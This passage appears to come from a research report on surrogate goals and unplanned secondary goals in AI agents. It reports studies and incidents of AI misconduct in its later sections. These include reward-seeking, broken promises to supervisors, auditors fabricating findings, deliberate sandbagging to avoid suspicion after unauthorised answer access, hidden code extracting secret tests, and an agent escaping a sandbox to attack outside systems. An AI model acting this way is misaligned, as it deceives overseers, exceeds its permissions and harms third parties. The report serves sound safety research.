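A broader penalty on all self-modification would do more damage. Everitt and colleagues note that it would discourage harmless improvements, such as code that runs faster but behaves the same, and that it may be hard to exempt only these. Omohundro doubts that such a penalty would even work, because an agent averse to editing its own code might build another agent to do the computations it couldn't do itself. Baumann's proposal handles this better if the agent cares about its successors' goals, however they acquire them.

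Valuing one's goals can also use up resources. Miller and colleagues describe a fictional paperclip-making AI that changes its goals to win people's trust, then uses considerable computing power to search for any mechanism its past self may have planted to restore the old ones. An agent with a surrogate goal could waste its principal's resources in the same way. Valuing its goals would also make the agent vulnerable to an extortionist who threatens to tamper with them. And it wouldn't stop the agent from hiding a goal, since the agent can do that without changing the goal.

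### Choosing a policy instead of changing goals

Baumann thinks that an agent using updateless decision theory wouldn't need to modify itself. Such an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation it might meet. It picks the policy that does best overall, including through its effect on people who can predict the agent's actions, and follows that policy even when another act would be better at the time.

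Suppose Alice has only her original goals, so she doesn't mind spheres, and Bob can predict how she will respond to any threat. If she decides case by case, she refuses every sphere threat, because she would lose 10 units by paying and nothing by refusing. Bob foresees this and threatens to kill her instead, so she loses 19. An updateless Alice compares policies before any threat arrives. If she adopts a policy of paying nine times in ten under either threat, Bob threatens spheres and she loses only 9.45. She then usually pays, even though refusing on that occasion would lose her nothing.

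This removes all three temptations. Alice has no surrogate goal to delete, she wants Bob to know her policy, and she doesn't need to protect herself against a sphere that doesn't bother her. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise notes that an agent doesn't need a broad change in its preferences, only a concession-equivalent policy. Under such a policy, the agent gives in to surrogate threats as often as it would to original threats that are equally credible and equally burdensome for the threatener.

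Alice still has to choose a policy, and one option is to refuse every threat. If Bob would then give up, she would lose nothing. If he would kill her with a probability above 9.45%, she would do worse than by paying to prevent spheres. Bob may also have a policy of his own, such as carrying out threats against anyone who always refuses. Updateless decision theory alone doesn't let either of them predict what the other will do.

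Bob must also believe that Alice will give something up to prevent an outcome she doesn't care about. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore treats the decision to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment in its own right. An agent that doesn't already reason this way must commit to doing so and convince others that it has.

### Bans on changing values

A developer could forbid an AI to change its values so that it neither deletes its surrogate goal nor keeps adding new ones. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk worries that such a ban would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal later. In its example, developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals try to prevent misalignment by strictly prohibiting any change of values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the surviving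 AI would face further threats without one.

A ban on changing an AI's values helps to preserve a surrogate goal if the AI already has one, but otherwise prevents the AI from adopting it. A concession-equivalent policy might still be allowed, since it needn't change the AI's values, but only if the developers haven't also restricted such commitments.

The Center suggests an exception for cases where the change adds a surrogate goal and the AI can't consult any humans. It thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. The risk depends on how the AI recognises a surrogate goal. Permitting additions and forbidding deletions wouldn't be enough, because an AI could add a term that exactly cancels one of its existing concerns. Developers would need to require that the added goal not interfere with existing ones, and the AI would have to judge this for itself, since the exception applies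 only when it has no one to ask.

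## Ways to limit the waste and how they performed in tests

A designer can limit what an agent wastes on a surrogate goal by choosing what the goal is about, when it applies and how the agent weighs it. Baumann proposed most of these options and assessed them by argument alone. Oesterheld and colleagues, who knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals, tested some of them on language models.

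### A rare event unrelated to the intended goal

Alice can ignore 42.82 cm platinum spheres as long as she expects nobody to make one. Baumann adds that the event a surrogate goal aims to prevent should be unrelated to the intended goal. If Alice had chosen preventing murder as her surrogate goal, Bob could violate both her old goal and her new one with a single death threat, so the surrogate would protect nothing. She would also have to worry about every other murder in the world.

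Bob can also combine unrelated threats, such as killing Alice and making the sphere. She can't rule this out by caring more about the sphere than about her life, because a threatener could still raise the stakes by adding anything else she minds. To prevent this, Baumann suggests that larger spheres should count as worse.

A participant in an online discussion suggested very specific computations as a target. Anyone is unlikely to run one by chance, and the threatener can choose how much to spend, since a longer computation uses more electricity. But an agent that expected a threat would have far more people to watch, because an enormous number of people have computers, whereas at most about 180 hoards of platinum are large enough for a sphere.

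### A goal that applies only under threat

A dormant goal works better when people sometimes cause the target event for their own reasons, because it applies only when the event carries out a threat. But the agent will sometimes mistake ordinary offers for threats, and when real threats are rare, these false alarms can outnumber them. If it receives 1,000 ordinary offers for every threat and classifies 99% of each correctly, it will mistake about ten offers for threats for every real threat. A rare target limits the damage, because a misread offer matters only if it also involves a platinum sphere, so it makes sense to use both safeguards together.

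Even people disagree about where hard bargaining ends and threats begin. In one example that Oesterheld and colleagues used to instruct their models, a bestselling author will leave a publishing house unless it adds $300,000 to the promotion budget. In another, an employee will join a competitor unless he gets a raise. The researchers treat both as threats, though many managers would call them negotiation. An agent that agreed with the managers would ignore the matching surrogate threats, so the author would have to go back to threatening to leave.

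Baumann also considers a surrogate goal whose violation the principal would welcome. For example, Alice might dread Bob giving money to a children's hospital. If she refused to pay him, he would carry out his threat by donating to the hospital. Without a trigger, this would be a terrible surrogate goal because she would also try to stop everyone else's donations to the hospital. Baumann thinks a dormant goal could perhaps avoid this problem, but he calls the variant particularly brittle.

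### Matching the original threat

If the price of platinum doubles, Bob may go back to threatening murder. Baumann therefore suggests a rule that picks a different surrogate in each situation, so that threats stay about as attractive as they would have been without a surrogate.

Burning money comes close to such a rule. If it would take $100 to hurt the principal, the threatener can burn $100 instead, regardless of the price of platinum. Using burned money also limits the harm from jokers, since someone who burns a $10 note does only as much damage, by the agent's standards, as they could have done by spending $10 to harm the principal.

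The agent has to estimate how much harm the same sum could have done to the user if it hadn't been burned. Oesterheld and colleagues instructed their models to consider this harm and disregard the actual effect of burning the money. If Bob has no effective way to hurt Alice with $100, the agent shouldn't mind him burning it.

A surrogate threat should also affect the same people as the original. If Alice's brother and sister would each pay as much as she would to save her life, Bob can extort three people with one death threat but only Alice with a threat involving a sphere. The siblings could all adopt her surrogate goal. But people whose goals overlap only partly may not want to share a surrogate, because they could pay to stop threats that would otherwise target somebody else. Baumann imagines a common rule that assigns similar surrogates to similar goals. He doesn't know how agents would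 agree on it, and some might be tempted to break it by choosing an unusual surrogate that few people threaten.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed setting a lower limit on the agent's utility function instead of adding a goal, so that a threatener gains nothing by threatening anything worse than that limit. The agent then wastes no resources on an added goal. But if it considers all disasters below the limit equally bad, it also has no reason to stop an accident that bad from getting worse.

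### Settling for enough

In the earlier worked example, an agent with steady prevention spent 61 of its 100 units on averting an otherwise certain loss of 1,000,000. An agent that satisfices might only have to reduce the risk to 1%, so it would spend 23 units and stop, however large the loss. Satisficing helps much less with fading prevention, where reaching 1% risk takes 99 units.

The rule works badly once somebody makes a threat. If Bob is certain to make the sphere unless Alice pays, she may have to pay whatever he asks to get the risk below 1%. If he carries out only one threat in 200, the risk is already below 1% and she doesn't need to pay him anything. With a death threat, she would instead weigh the danger against the price. The rule would therefore have to apply only to spending when there is no threat, so the agent would again need to recognise threats.

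Satisficing can also be applied to the intended goal. SatisfIA, a research project, is exploring designs for AI agents that fulfil constraints, which it calls aspirations, instead of maximising an objective. A satisficing agent protects what its designer left out only if she sets the target low enough. The earlier agent, whose reward covered feature x but omitted feature y, kept moving resources from y to x. If its designer had asked only for x to reach 0, it would have stopped where utility was highest, but if she had asked for 5, utility would still have fallen from −3.1 to −148.

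### Changing responses instead of values

Under a concession-equivalent policy, Alice doesn't mind spheres, so she has no reason to guard platinum or campaign against it. She still has reason to discourage threats in general, because she usually gives in to them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk defines these policies with a cost ratio, r. The agent gives in to a surrogate threat as often as it would to an equally credible original threat that would cost the threatener r times as much to carry out. If r is slightly above 1, Bob prefers to threaten the sphere, and neither side has a reason to change its demands, except that Bob may ask for slightly more.

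A higher ratio can also compensate Bob for the risk that Alice isn't following the policy. Suppose he demands 10 units, she gives in nine times in ten, and he carries out every threat she refuses. If he loses 5 units by committing murder, a death threat is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 units to him. If he thinks there is a 2% chance that she would refuse every sphere threat, he switches to the sphere when the ratio r is above about 1.8. At 5%, r has to be above about 14.5. At 6%, no ratio is high enough, because a sphere threat would be worth less to him than a death threat even if he lost nothing by carrying it out.

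Oesterheld and colleagues mention another way to encourage threateners to target the surrogate, which is to make the agent slightly less willing to give in to original threats. But some threateners may ignore the surrogate out of incompetence, and the agent would then be more likely to refuse when the threatener could do real harm. In their experiment, they didn't change how the agent should respond to original threats.

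### Credibility without waste

Alice sees a doctor and looks both ways before crossing the road, so Bob can tell that she values her life. If her surrogate goal works as intended, he has no such evidence that she minds spheres. Baumann concludes that if behaviour is the main evidence of an agent's values, a surrogate goal can't be credible without interfering with the agent's other goals. Bob will doubt that Alice minds spheres and threaten her life instead, leaving her no better or worse off than she was without the surrogate goal.

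Alice could make her surrogate goal more credible by visibly spending resources on it. In the earlier figures, each deflected threat saves her 10 units. Suppose a 2-unit campaign against platinum spheres raises the chance that Bob believes her from 20% to 70%. The campaign saves her 5 units on average if he is certain to threaten her, but only half a unit if the chance of a threat is one in ten. Such waste might make sense for a bank that receives threats every week, but not for somebody who may never receive one.

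Spending is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Alice would happily fund the campaign even if she were only pretending to care about spheres. She would gain even more from convincing Bob than if she were sincere, since she could refuse every sphere threat and lose nothing, at least until he noticed that she never gives in. Bob would learn more from what she does when she thinks nobody is watching, but she can't deliberately show him that.

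Baumann hopes to avoid the trade-off by building advanced AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) caution that others would need to see much of how an agent makes its decisions before they could trust that it has an altered utility function. They think this is sometimes possible, but apparently not when the decisions take place in the minds of people with a stake in the outcome.

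Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens. In one example, a variant of their Chicken game, the second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0. The second driver would never choose this, because he does better by swerving whatever the first driver does.

The drivers again make their choices on paper first. If the first stays on course on paper and the second swerves, the second concedes in reality and the first pays him 3, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Under their agreement, every outcome on paper is worth half its original payoff plus 2.5. This leaves their incentives unchanged, but a crash on paper is worth −2 to each instead of −9, and neither driver does worse in any outcome. Neither has a new goal to waste resources on, and a court or the drivers' concern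 for their reputations can enforce the agreement. But both drivers have to agree to this beforehand. Alice can adopt a surrogate goal on her own, but she can't make such an agreement with an extortionist she has never met.

### An experiment with burning money

In an experiment published in April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues checked whether language models with the money-burning goal treated threats to burn money like ordinary threats, and whether the models otherwise behaved as before.

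The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 threat scenarios and corrected most of them by hand. Each scenario includes three versions of the threat. In an example they gave GPT-4 as a guide, an airline demands that an airport cut its landing fees by $30,000. In the original threat, the airline will cancel a route if the airport refuses, which would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million. In the surrogate threat, it will burn $100,000. In the pointless threat, it will spend $100,000 on cutting up pineapples. A model with the intended surrogate goal should give in to the threat to burn money as often as it would to the threat to cancel the route, and should ignore the pointless threat.

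In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this is because the texts models are trained on contain few pointless threats. If a character in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, he probably has a reason to think the other person would mind. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore pointless threats and give in to highly effective ones. They sampled 20 answers to each scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

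Another 1,216 scenarios tested non-interference. In each, real banknotes are at risk of burning, but nobody is making a threat. The burning is deliberate in 266 scenarios, 72% of which involve performance art, and accidental in the other 950. Some scenarios use the word "threat" to mean danger, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash. The model can either try to save the money or do something else. Saving it is sometimes sensible even without the surrogate goal, since a fire can do other damage, so the tests compared each model's choices with and without that goal.

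### Three ways to give a model the goal

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 exactly like a threatener spending $1,000 on harming the user, and to disregard the surrogate goal in every other situation. The prompt also included short texts labelled as surrogate threats, other threats or no threat. Some models answered straight away, while others first reasoned in writing.

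Another method was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples. The researchers collected GPT-3.5's answers to original threats and trained the model to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. The method worked surprisingly well, even though the answers discussed the original threats and never mentioned surrogate goals. GPT-3.5 learned more from its own answers than from those of the more capable GPT-4.

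The remaining method divided the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation:

1. Detection: the model decides whether somebody in the text is threatening to burn their own banknotes.
2. Translation: if so, the model rewrites the text with an ordinary threat of the same cost, so that the burning of $100,000 becomes a cancelled route.
3. Response: the model reads the rewritten text and decides whether to give in. If it detected no surrogate threat in the first step, it reads the original text instead.

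In the last step, the model sees nothing about surrogate goals. If detection and translation are perfect, it must respond to surrogate threats as it does to original ones, because it reads them only after they have been translated into original ones. It can't become stubborn on the grounds that burning money won't hurt the user, because it doesn't see that the threat is to burn money. The method resembles a dormant goal, with detection as the trigger. It also produces a concession-equivalent policy, since the model's values are unchanged when it makes its decision.

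### What the researchers found

Chance alone can make a model look inconsistent. If a model gives in half the time both with and without the surrogate goal, the rates observed in two samples of 20 answers will typically differ by about 16 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues squared the differences they observed and subtracted the part that chance would explain. The result can be negative when there is little or no real difference.

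| Method | Surrogate threats treated like original ones | Original threats treated as before | Pointless threats | Change when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no written reasoning | Poorly | Poorly | Varied by model | Over 10% |
| Prompt with written reasoning | Poorly | Poorly | Varied by model | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | Very well | Generally good | About 9% |
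| Three steps | Close second | Very well | Good | 1–5% |

The last column gives the approximate change in how likely a model was to try to save the money. Oesterheld and colleagues think a change of more than 10% would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The 9% is for fine-tuned models that also received the simple prompt, so the prompt may have caused part of the change.

The three-step method did best here because it intervenes only when it detects a surrogate threat. When it works correctly in a scenario without a threat, the model reads the original text and answers as usual, so any real change in such a scenario must come from a false alarm in the first step.

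The prompt's poor results also matter for credibility. A threatener who read the prompt would find a clear instruction to treat burnt money like money spent on harming the user, but would be wrong to expect the model to respond to both threats alike. Reading an agent's instructions isn't enough to know how it will behave, so a threatener would need to test the agent or understand much more about how it works.

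Adding the surrogate goal by fine-tuning or the three-step method had little or no effect on the models' scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on these tests with the simple prompt, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but GPT-4, which was similarly capable, did as well as before. On a test of truthfulness, only the simple prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models.

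Another test measured whether the models agreed with statements about their values and personality. The surrogate goal changed few of their answers. But the models refused to answer so often that only 197 statements were left for comparison. None of these came from the set about wanting to acquire wealth, and only five came from the set about wanting powerful positions. The test therefore shows almost nothing about whether a surrogate goal makes a model more eager to gather resources.

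### How far the results go

The percentages for behaviour outside threats are rough, because they are square roots of average squared changes. A figure of 5% could mean that every choice became 5 percentage points more or less likely, or that one scenario in a hundred shifted by 50 points and the rest didn't change. The second pattern might be much more serious if the affected choice were expensive. Squaring also hides the direction of a change, so some models may have become less likely to save the money.

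The amount of waste also depends on how often the agent comes across burning money. If it makes 10,000 decisions and ten of them involve burning banknotes, a 10% change alters about one decision at most. This is reassuring for an agent that only handles what its user brings it, but an agent that works on its own for weeks could look for money to save, or gather resources to prevent more burning. Nobody tested this, as each scenario offered two actions and ended with a single choice.

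The threat scenarios were just as simple, since the model could only give in or refuse. A real business threatened with negative advertisements could also run a positive campaign, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. The three-step method could cause waste here, because in the last step the model believes that the negative advertisements are coming and might pay for a campaign against advertisements that nobody intends to run. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a wider choice of responses would require another translation step at the end. Threats involving three parties raise a similar problem, because the original threat might involve someone whom burning money wouldn't affect.

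The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Oesterheld and colleagues did their fine-tuning in April 2024. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes in detection and translation. But with a simple prompt, a more capable model might infer sooner that it can safely ignore a burnt banknote. The three-step results for GPT-3.5 are particularly unreliable because it often refused to translate the threats and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

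No threatener took part in the experiment either, so it doesn't show whether anyone would switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats compared with original ones. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for tests that would start with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more complex simulated environments. These tests would look for models that make rash commitments or misunderstand safe Pareto improvements. They aren't designed to measure how much an agent with a surrogate goal spends on it when nobody is making threats.

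## Unplanned secondary goals in language models

The money-burning experiment tested a goal that its designers wanted the models to have, but language models can also pursue goals that nobody wanted. To study these, researchers plant one in a model, look for goals that emerge during ordinary training, or examine what went wrong when an agent misbehaved. By planting a goal, researchers can see how it changes behaviour, but not how often such goals arise by themselves. Studies of ordinary training can address that question, though researchers must infer the goal from what the model does. Incidents are the hardest to interpret, because nobody set up a comparison beforehand and several explanations usually fit.

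### Models trained to please someone

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please its users, one to please OpenAI's leadership, and one to please the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training.

To train each goal into the model, the researchers put it in a simulated workplace whose documents contained conflicting preferences, and told it to act for one party. They kept only the runs in which its final action matched that party's wishes. The model then rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared as its own goal rather than an instruction, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten runs.

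The researchers then tested whether the goal affected ordinary programming. To control what the model believed the grader and users wanted, they trained it further on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, which are two ways of building the same list in Python. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies write list comprehensions at different rates, the difference shows whose preferences the model follows.

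When the grader was compared with users on short Python problems, the two copies of the grader-pleasing version differed by 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. The other two versions also sided with the parties they had learned to please. A goal learned from workplace decisions thus also affected the style of unrelated code. Højmark and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues (2025) had earlier used similar documents to teach models what reward models prefer, and that those models also acted on what they had learned.

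On three other sets of tests, the user-pleasing version still slightly favoured the grader over users. The original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favour the grader, so the researchers had in effect added one secondary goal to a model that had another. The planted goal moved the model towards users, but not enough to overcome its existing tendency.

A planted goal can also affect behaviour in unexpected situations. In an early trial, the version of the model trained to please leadership learned only that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that OpenAI's leadership must endorse EU law, and so it wrote comprehensions. The later documents therefore always describe two parties that disagree.

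The experiment measures something closer to the weight w, which is how much one party's approval counts relative to another's. It doesn't measure wasted effort, because a comprehension and a for-loop do the same job, and the program works equally well whichever party the model follows.

### Does training make models seek reward?

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition covers both a model that values a high score for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it.

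Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that does what they intend behaves the same way. Shah and colleagues had this problem with their blue agent and solved it by replacing the expert with one that went the wrong way. The invented documents serve a similar purpose for language models, because they describe a grader that rewards something other than what the developers want.

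Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an older OpenAI model. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a high score more common. This run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that the public used. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style, every pairing of four parties, and both ways of assigning the preferences. The fourth party was EU law, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code.

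They measured the difference between two copies in log-odds:

Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

R₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party wants the opposite, and R₂ is the rate when they swap preferences. Log-odds are useful because a rate that starts at 95% has little room to rise, so a difference in percentages would understate the effect.

Δ, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose from the early to the late checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, leadership and EU law. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on harder programming exercises.

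A rival explanation is that later checkpoints are better at absorbing documents. The flat results for the other parties don't rule this out, since better absorption would strengthen an existing preference for the grader without creating a preference among the others. Højmark and colleagues examined this separately, along with the later checkpoints' longer reasoning, and found that neither adequately explained the rise.

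Another experiment tested a choice that matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
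| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. Even without any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing changed little. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly eliminated the lie, even though they also described leaders who wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

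The documents described what each party rewards, not how AI systems respond, so the model wasn't just copying a character. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because models often recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer the tester seems to want. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's style. The design therefore deals with prompting better than most designs do, though the honesty documents described situations much like the one in the test.

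Here the models complete the programming task, so the loss in U is the broken promise. In some of the selected transcripts, models also put effort into satisfying the grader. One added irrelevant text-processing code because a hidden grading file checked for it. Nobody measured how much of this work the models did in total.

### How general the result is

Training a model to cheat on tests seems to strengthen reward-seeking, but the effect differed greatly between two models that Højmark and colleagues examined, both trained this way by outside researchers. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

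*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a small replication using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. Reinforcement learning had made o3 side with its grader, but the replication found no such effect in Olmo 3. This counts against treating reward-seeking as an automatic product of reinforcement learning, though it doesn't refute the o3 result, since the models and their training differ in many ways.

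According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic researchers located an internal representation of the grader in a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and suppressed it during training. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation had been affecting both. This evidence is harder to explain as role-play than a transcript in which a model talks about graders. But a model could also raise its reward by using information about its grader to work out what the task is, so the finding doesn't establish that Claude Fable 5 wants reward at the developers' expense.

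### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Working out what the grader rewards helps a model in nearly every training environment, while a trick that works in one environment is useless in the next. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

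*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The model's skill at each approach improves separately with practice, and training makes the more successful approach more common. Both can eventually reach a perfect score, so which one becomes dominant depends on which is more successful before their scores converge.

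A simplified version with invented numbers makes the mechanism visible. Let p be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, and g the advantage in average score that such reasoning brings. Training changes p at the rate

dp/dt = α · p²(1 − p)² · g

where α sets the speed of learning. The formula makes a rare habit grow slowly. Meanwhile the model's ordinary skill improves, and g shrinks to zero. What matters is the total push, which is α times g added up over the whole of training.

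Suppose p starts at 1% and the total push from one environment is 10. Then p ends at 1.1%, because ordinary skill catches up first. Now suppose the habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully between environments, while ordinary skill doesn't carry over at all. With ten environments, the push is 100 and p ends at 16%, and with twelve, p ends at 89%.

| Starting share | Environments needed for reward reasoning to exceed half of attempts |
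|---|---|
| 1% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 102 |

A habit that starts out ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments. The fuller simulations in *Physics of RL* have a similar boundary, which is nearly straight when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

The conclusion assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skill does. Readers of the post questioned its assumptions and its categories. One pointed out that reasoning about reward may depend on ordinary skill in each environment, in which case a model would do better to develop that skill without the extra reasoning. The same reader noted that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training might therefore favour general competence as much as reward-seeking.

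Even if training does favour goals that lead to high scores, a model may end up with a goal other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally. It also says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because developers can change training prompts to ask for something closer to what the grader rewards. A model that follows the prompts then scores nearly as well as one that seeks reward.

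### A reward for alarming findings

Training can also produce a bad secondary goal even when the model doesn't reason about graders. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train a model to investigate other models and find hidden behaviours. They first rewarded the auditor, a small Anthropic model called Haiku 4.5, according to how concerning its results looked. In another attempt, they planted a hidden behaviour in each target model and gave a pass-or-fail reward. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

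This is an example of Goodhart's law in a job where the damage is easy to see. The principal wants true findings, but the auditor spends its investigation producing frightening ones. A designer can explain this without assuming that the auditor wanted reward, because each habit earned a high score and training reinforced it.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and made sure half the training cases had nothing to find. The new auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Correcting the reward was enough here, but it may not be for a model that has learned to work out what each new grader rewards.

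### Access that the task didn't include

Resource-taking is harder to study than coding style because researchers have to decide what an agent was entitled to use. The clearest cases involve access to answers and tests. Højmark and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

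OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR, an evaluation group that tested the model before release, detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model looked for or opened their own grading scripts in up to a third of runs on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking.

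Opening a grading script is weak evidence by itself, because programmers new to a project also read its tests to find out what the code should do. Planting code to extract secret tests is much harder to explain as curiosity or a mistake. But these models took access that would raise their score on the task they were doing, so the cases fit a misspecified objective better than a general tendency to acquire resources.

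*Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more serious incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent got out of a hacking test that should have been isolated, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions so that its researchers could see what the models were capable of.

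Commentators disagree about what such incidents mean. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, contrasts the view that models are slipping out of their makers' control with the more mundane view that the companies' network security and testing were slapdash. Poor isolation explains how the agent could get out, but not why it tried. Even a perfectly contained agent might try to get out, and no one outside the company would hear about it.

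Developers put effort into isolating agents. *Let It Flow* (2025), for example, describes a training system for ROME, an open agent model, that runs each task in its own sandbox with its own limits on network access. Such limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't change what it would do if it found a gap in them.

The Hugging Face incident can also be explained without a secondary goal. The agent's assigned task was to break into computers, and it may have misjudged which ones it was allowed to attack. To distinguish this from a secondary goal of gaining more access, one would need to know whether the outside systems offered anything that helped with the test, and whether the agent would still have attacked them if they hadn't.

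*ClashBench*, where agents displaced other running jobs, leaves that last question open too, because they took what their tasks required.

### Role-play and ordinary waste

Language models are trained on many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and a dramatic test scenario may simply prompt them to continue one. If so, their behaviour should depend heavily on how the scenario is presented. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 agents, using scenarios with no malicious request or faulty tool. In one, an assistant summarises patient records in an overwhelmed hospital. Under time pressure, it could send the records to an outside service that would process them faster, which would amount to taking extra computing power against the patients' interests.

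A second language model judged whether each agent's reasoning and actions were risky, and people checked some of its verdicts. Chen and colleagues found misaligned behaviour across the models. How often it occurred depended strongly on the persona they gave the agent and on whether they presented the situation as real. Settings that control the randomness of a model's answers had little effect, and instructions to behave safely did not work reliably.

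Because an agent's behaviour is sensitive to framing, the rate of misbehaviour in one set of scenarios is weak evidence of how often it would misbehave at work. Role-play can still cause real harm, such as leaked patient records, and an agent's employer also gives it a role. But role-play does weaken the inference that the agent has a stable goal. An agent with a fixed secondary goal should pursue it under many different personas, whereas one that is following a persona should stop when the persona changes.

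Most of what agents waste probably has nothing to do with goals of any kind. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, define a run as wasteful if the agent could have done at least as well for less, or better for no more. Let τ be the whole run and e one step in it. The step's contribution is

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e)

where researchers estimate the second term by removing or neutralising the step and running the rest again. If ΔU(e) is zero and the step wasn't free, the agent could have saved the resources.

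The common causes Liu and Li list are ordinary. Agents keep tool results they no longer need, fetch the same information twice, and retry actions that can't succeed. Agents that write software use a large share of their computing on code review because they transmit the full code repeatedly. Someone who saw only the bill might suspect that such an agent was gathering computing power for itself.

Removing a step can show that it was wasted, but not why the agent took it. To find out why, researchers need to change which actions would serve a suspected goal and see whether the wasteful behaviour changes too. An agent that rents extra processors out of carelessness should do so whether or not it has another use for them, but one that rents them to raise its score should stop once it believes they no longer affect the score. Højmark and colleagues made this kind of comparison for coding style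 and honesty, and researchers could extend it to spending.

### What has been measured about blocking

The o3 experiments measure whose preference a model follows when two parties disagree. The models had no opportunity to stop either party from acting, so the results don't show whether a reward-seeker would obstruct users to protect its score. Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that an extreme reward-seeker would try to seize control of the grading process. This would count as blocking if it also kept developers from correcting the grader.

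*ClashBench* comes closer, because its agents did stop other people's work. But they did so only to get a processor or a meeting room, and would have had no reason to interfere if a second one had been free. An agent with a prevention goal has a reason to interfere even when resources are plentiful, as Alice does with anyone who owns enough platinum.

Researchers could test for this by giving an agent an ordinary task, a budget, an event to avoid and a colleague who might innocently cause that event. They could vary how likely the colleague is to cause it and how much it costs to stop him. Under the allocation rule, an agent that really disvalues the event should spend more on stopping him as the expected loss rises, and leave him alone when the expected loss is low enough. An agent that is playing a part, or has misread its instructions, has no particular reason to adjust its spending this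 way.
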